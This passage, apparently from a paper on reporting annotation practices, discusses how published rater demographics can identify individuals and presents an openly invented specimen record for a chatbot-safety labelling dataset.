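Detailed descriptions can also reveal who the raters are. In ToxiREX, age band, gender and country alone single out 12 of the 17 raters. The table also gives their degree programme or type of post, so classmates and colleagues could probably recognise several of them and learn their religion or sexuality. If a team publishes individual labels with the same rater codes, those classmates and colleagues could look up which comments a particular person considered harmless.

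Larger pools reduce this risk but do not remove it. Mohammadi and colleagues list combinations of gender, age, ethnicity, education and region for the raters of their sexism dataset. Even after they removed rare combinations, several of the remaining ones appear to describe only one rater in English or Spanish.

To protect its raters without discarding their labels, a team can publish every label with a random rater code used only for that dataset, report backgrounds as group totals, and share the file linking codes to backgrounds only with researchers who sign an agreement. Outsiders will take longer to check for group differences, but that delay is reasonable when the traits include religion or sexuality. Raters should know before they start what the team will publish, and they should be free to skip questions, as one ToxiREX rater evidently did. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that reporting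 rules should not push teams into collecting sensitive facts they do not need.

### A specimen record

Compiling most of a good record takes almost no extra work when the labelling ends, because the team already has the instructions, pay rates and rater codes. Recovering such details later is expensive. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that extracting and checking them for 41 papers took €6,300 of staff time.

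The main extra cost is asking raters about their backgrounds. At $9.50 an hour, a two-minute questionnaire costs about $0.32 per rater, or $16 for 50 raters and $158 for 500. Surveying 500 raters would add 60% to the cost of 5,000 quick crowd labels, which is only about $260. For expert labels, the added cost is negligible. A team can save money by asking only about traits it has a reason to analyse.

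The following record describes an imaginary safety dataset, and all of its figures are invented:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To compare filters for unsafe chatbot replies to adults in the United Kingdom and India |
| Items | 1,000 replies in English, drawn at random from conversations that users agreed to share; 200 are about medicines |
| Raters | 100 crowdworkers, 50 in each country, and 6 nurses, 3 in each country |
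| Recruitment | Open advertisement on one crowdsourcing site; 131 people took a short reading test and 112 passed. Nurses came through a professional association |
| Exclusions | 12 crowdworkers who failed two of three attention checks; a separate file contains their labels |
| Backgrounds | UK crowdworkers: 27 women, 23 men, 21 with degrees. Indian crowdworkers: 19 women, 31 men, 38 with degrees. Ethnicity optional, in each country's own categories |
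| Pay and time | Crowdworkers: $18 an hour, median 30 seconds per label. Nurses: $50 an hour, median 70 seconds |
| Instructions | Full text and all 12 examples attached. "Unsafe" includes polite advice that could cause injury. Revised once, after a pilot on 30 other replies |
| Assignment | 100 replies per rater, chosen at random and shuffled separately for each person |
| Labels per item | 10 from crowdworkers (5 per country), plus 3 from nurses for replies about medicines; 10,600 labels in total |
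| Combined label | "Unsafe" if at least 5 of 10 crowdworkers chose it, including 41 exact ties. The nurses' majority is a separate label |
| Agreement | Krippendorff's alpha: 0.41 in the UK, 0.44 in India, 0.58 among nurses. Cross-kappa between the two crowds: 0.35, or 0.82 adjusted |
| Consistency | Raters relabelled 10 of their replies after two weeks and repeated their own label 83% of the time |
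| Use of AI | No machine labels. Raters agreed not to use chatbots; on 8 extra replies that popular chatbots get wrong, no rater made more than 2 of the same errors |
| Rater codes | One random code per person, used throughout this dataset and nowhere else |
| Public files | Every label with its rater's code, plus the country for crowdworkers. Nurses' countries withheld, because there are only 3 nurses in each |
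| Files on request | Other background details, for researchers who sign a privacy agreement |
| Known gaps | Only 4 raters over 65. The Indian crowd has a far larger share of graduates than India's adult population |
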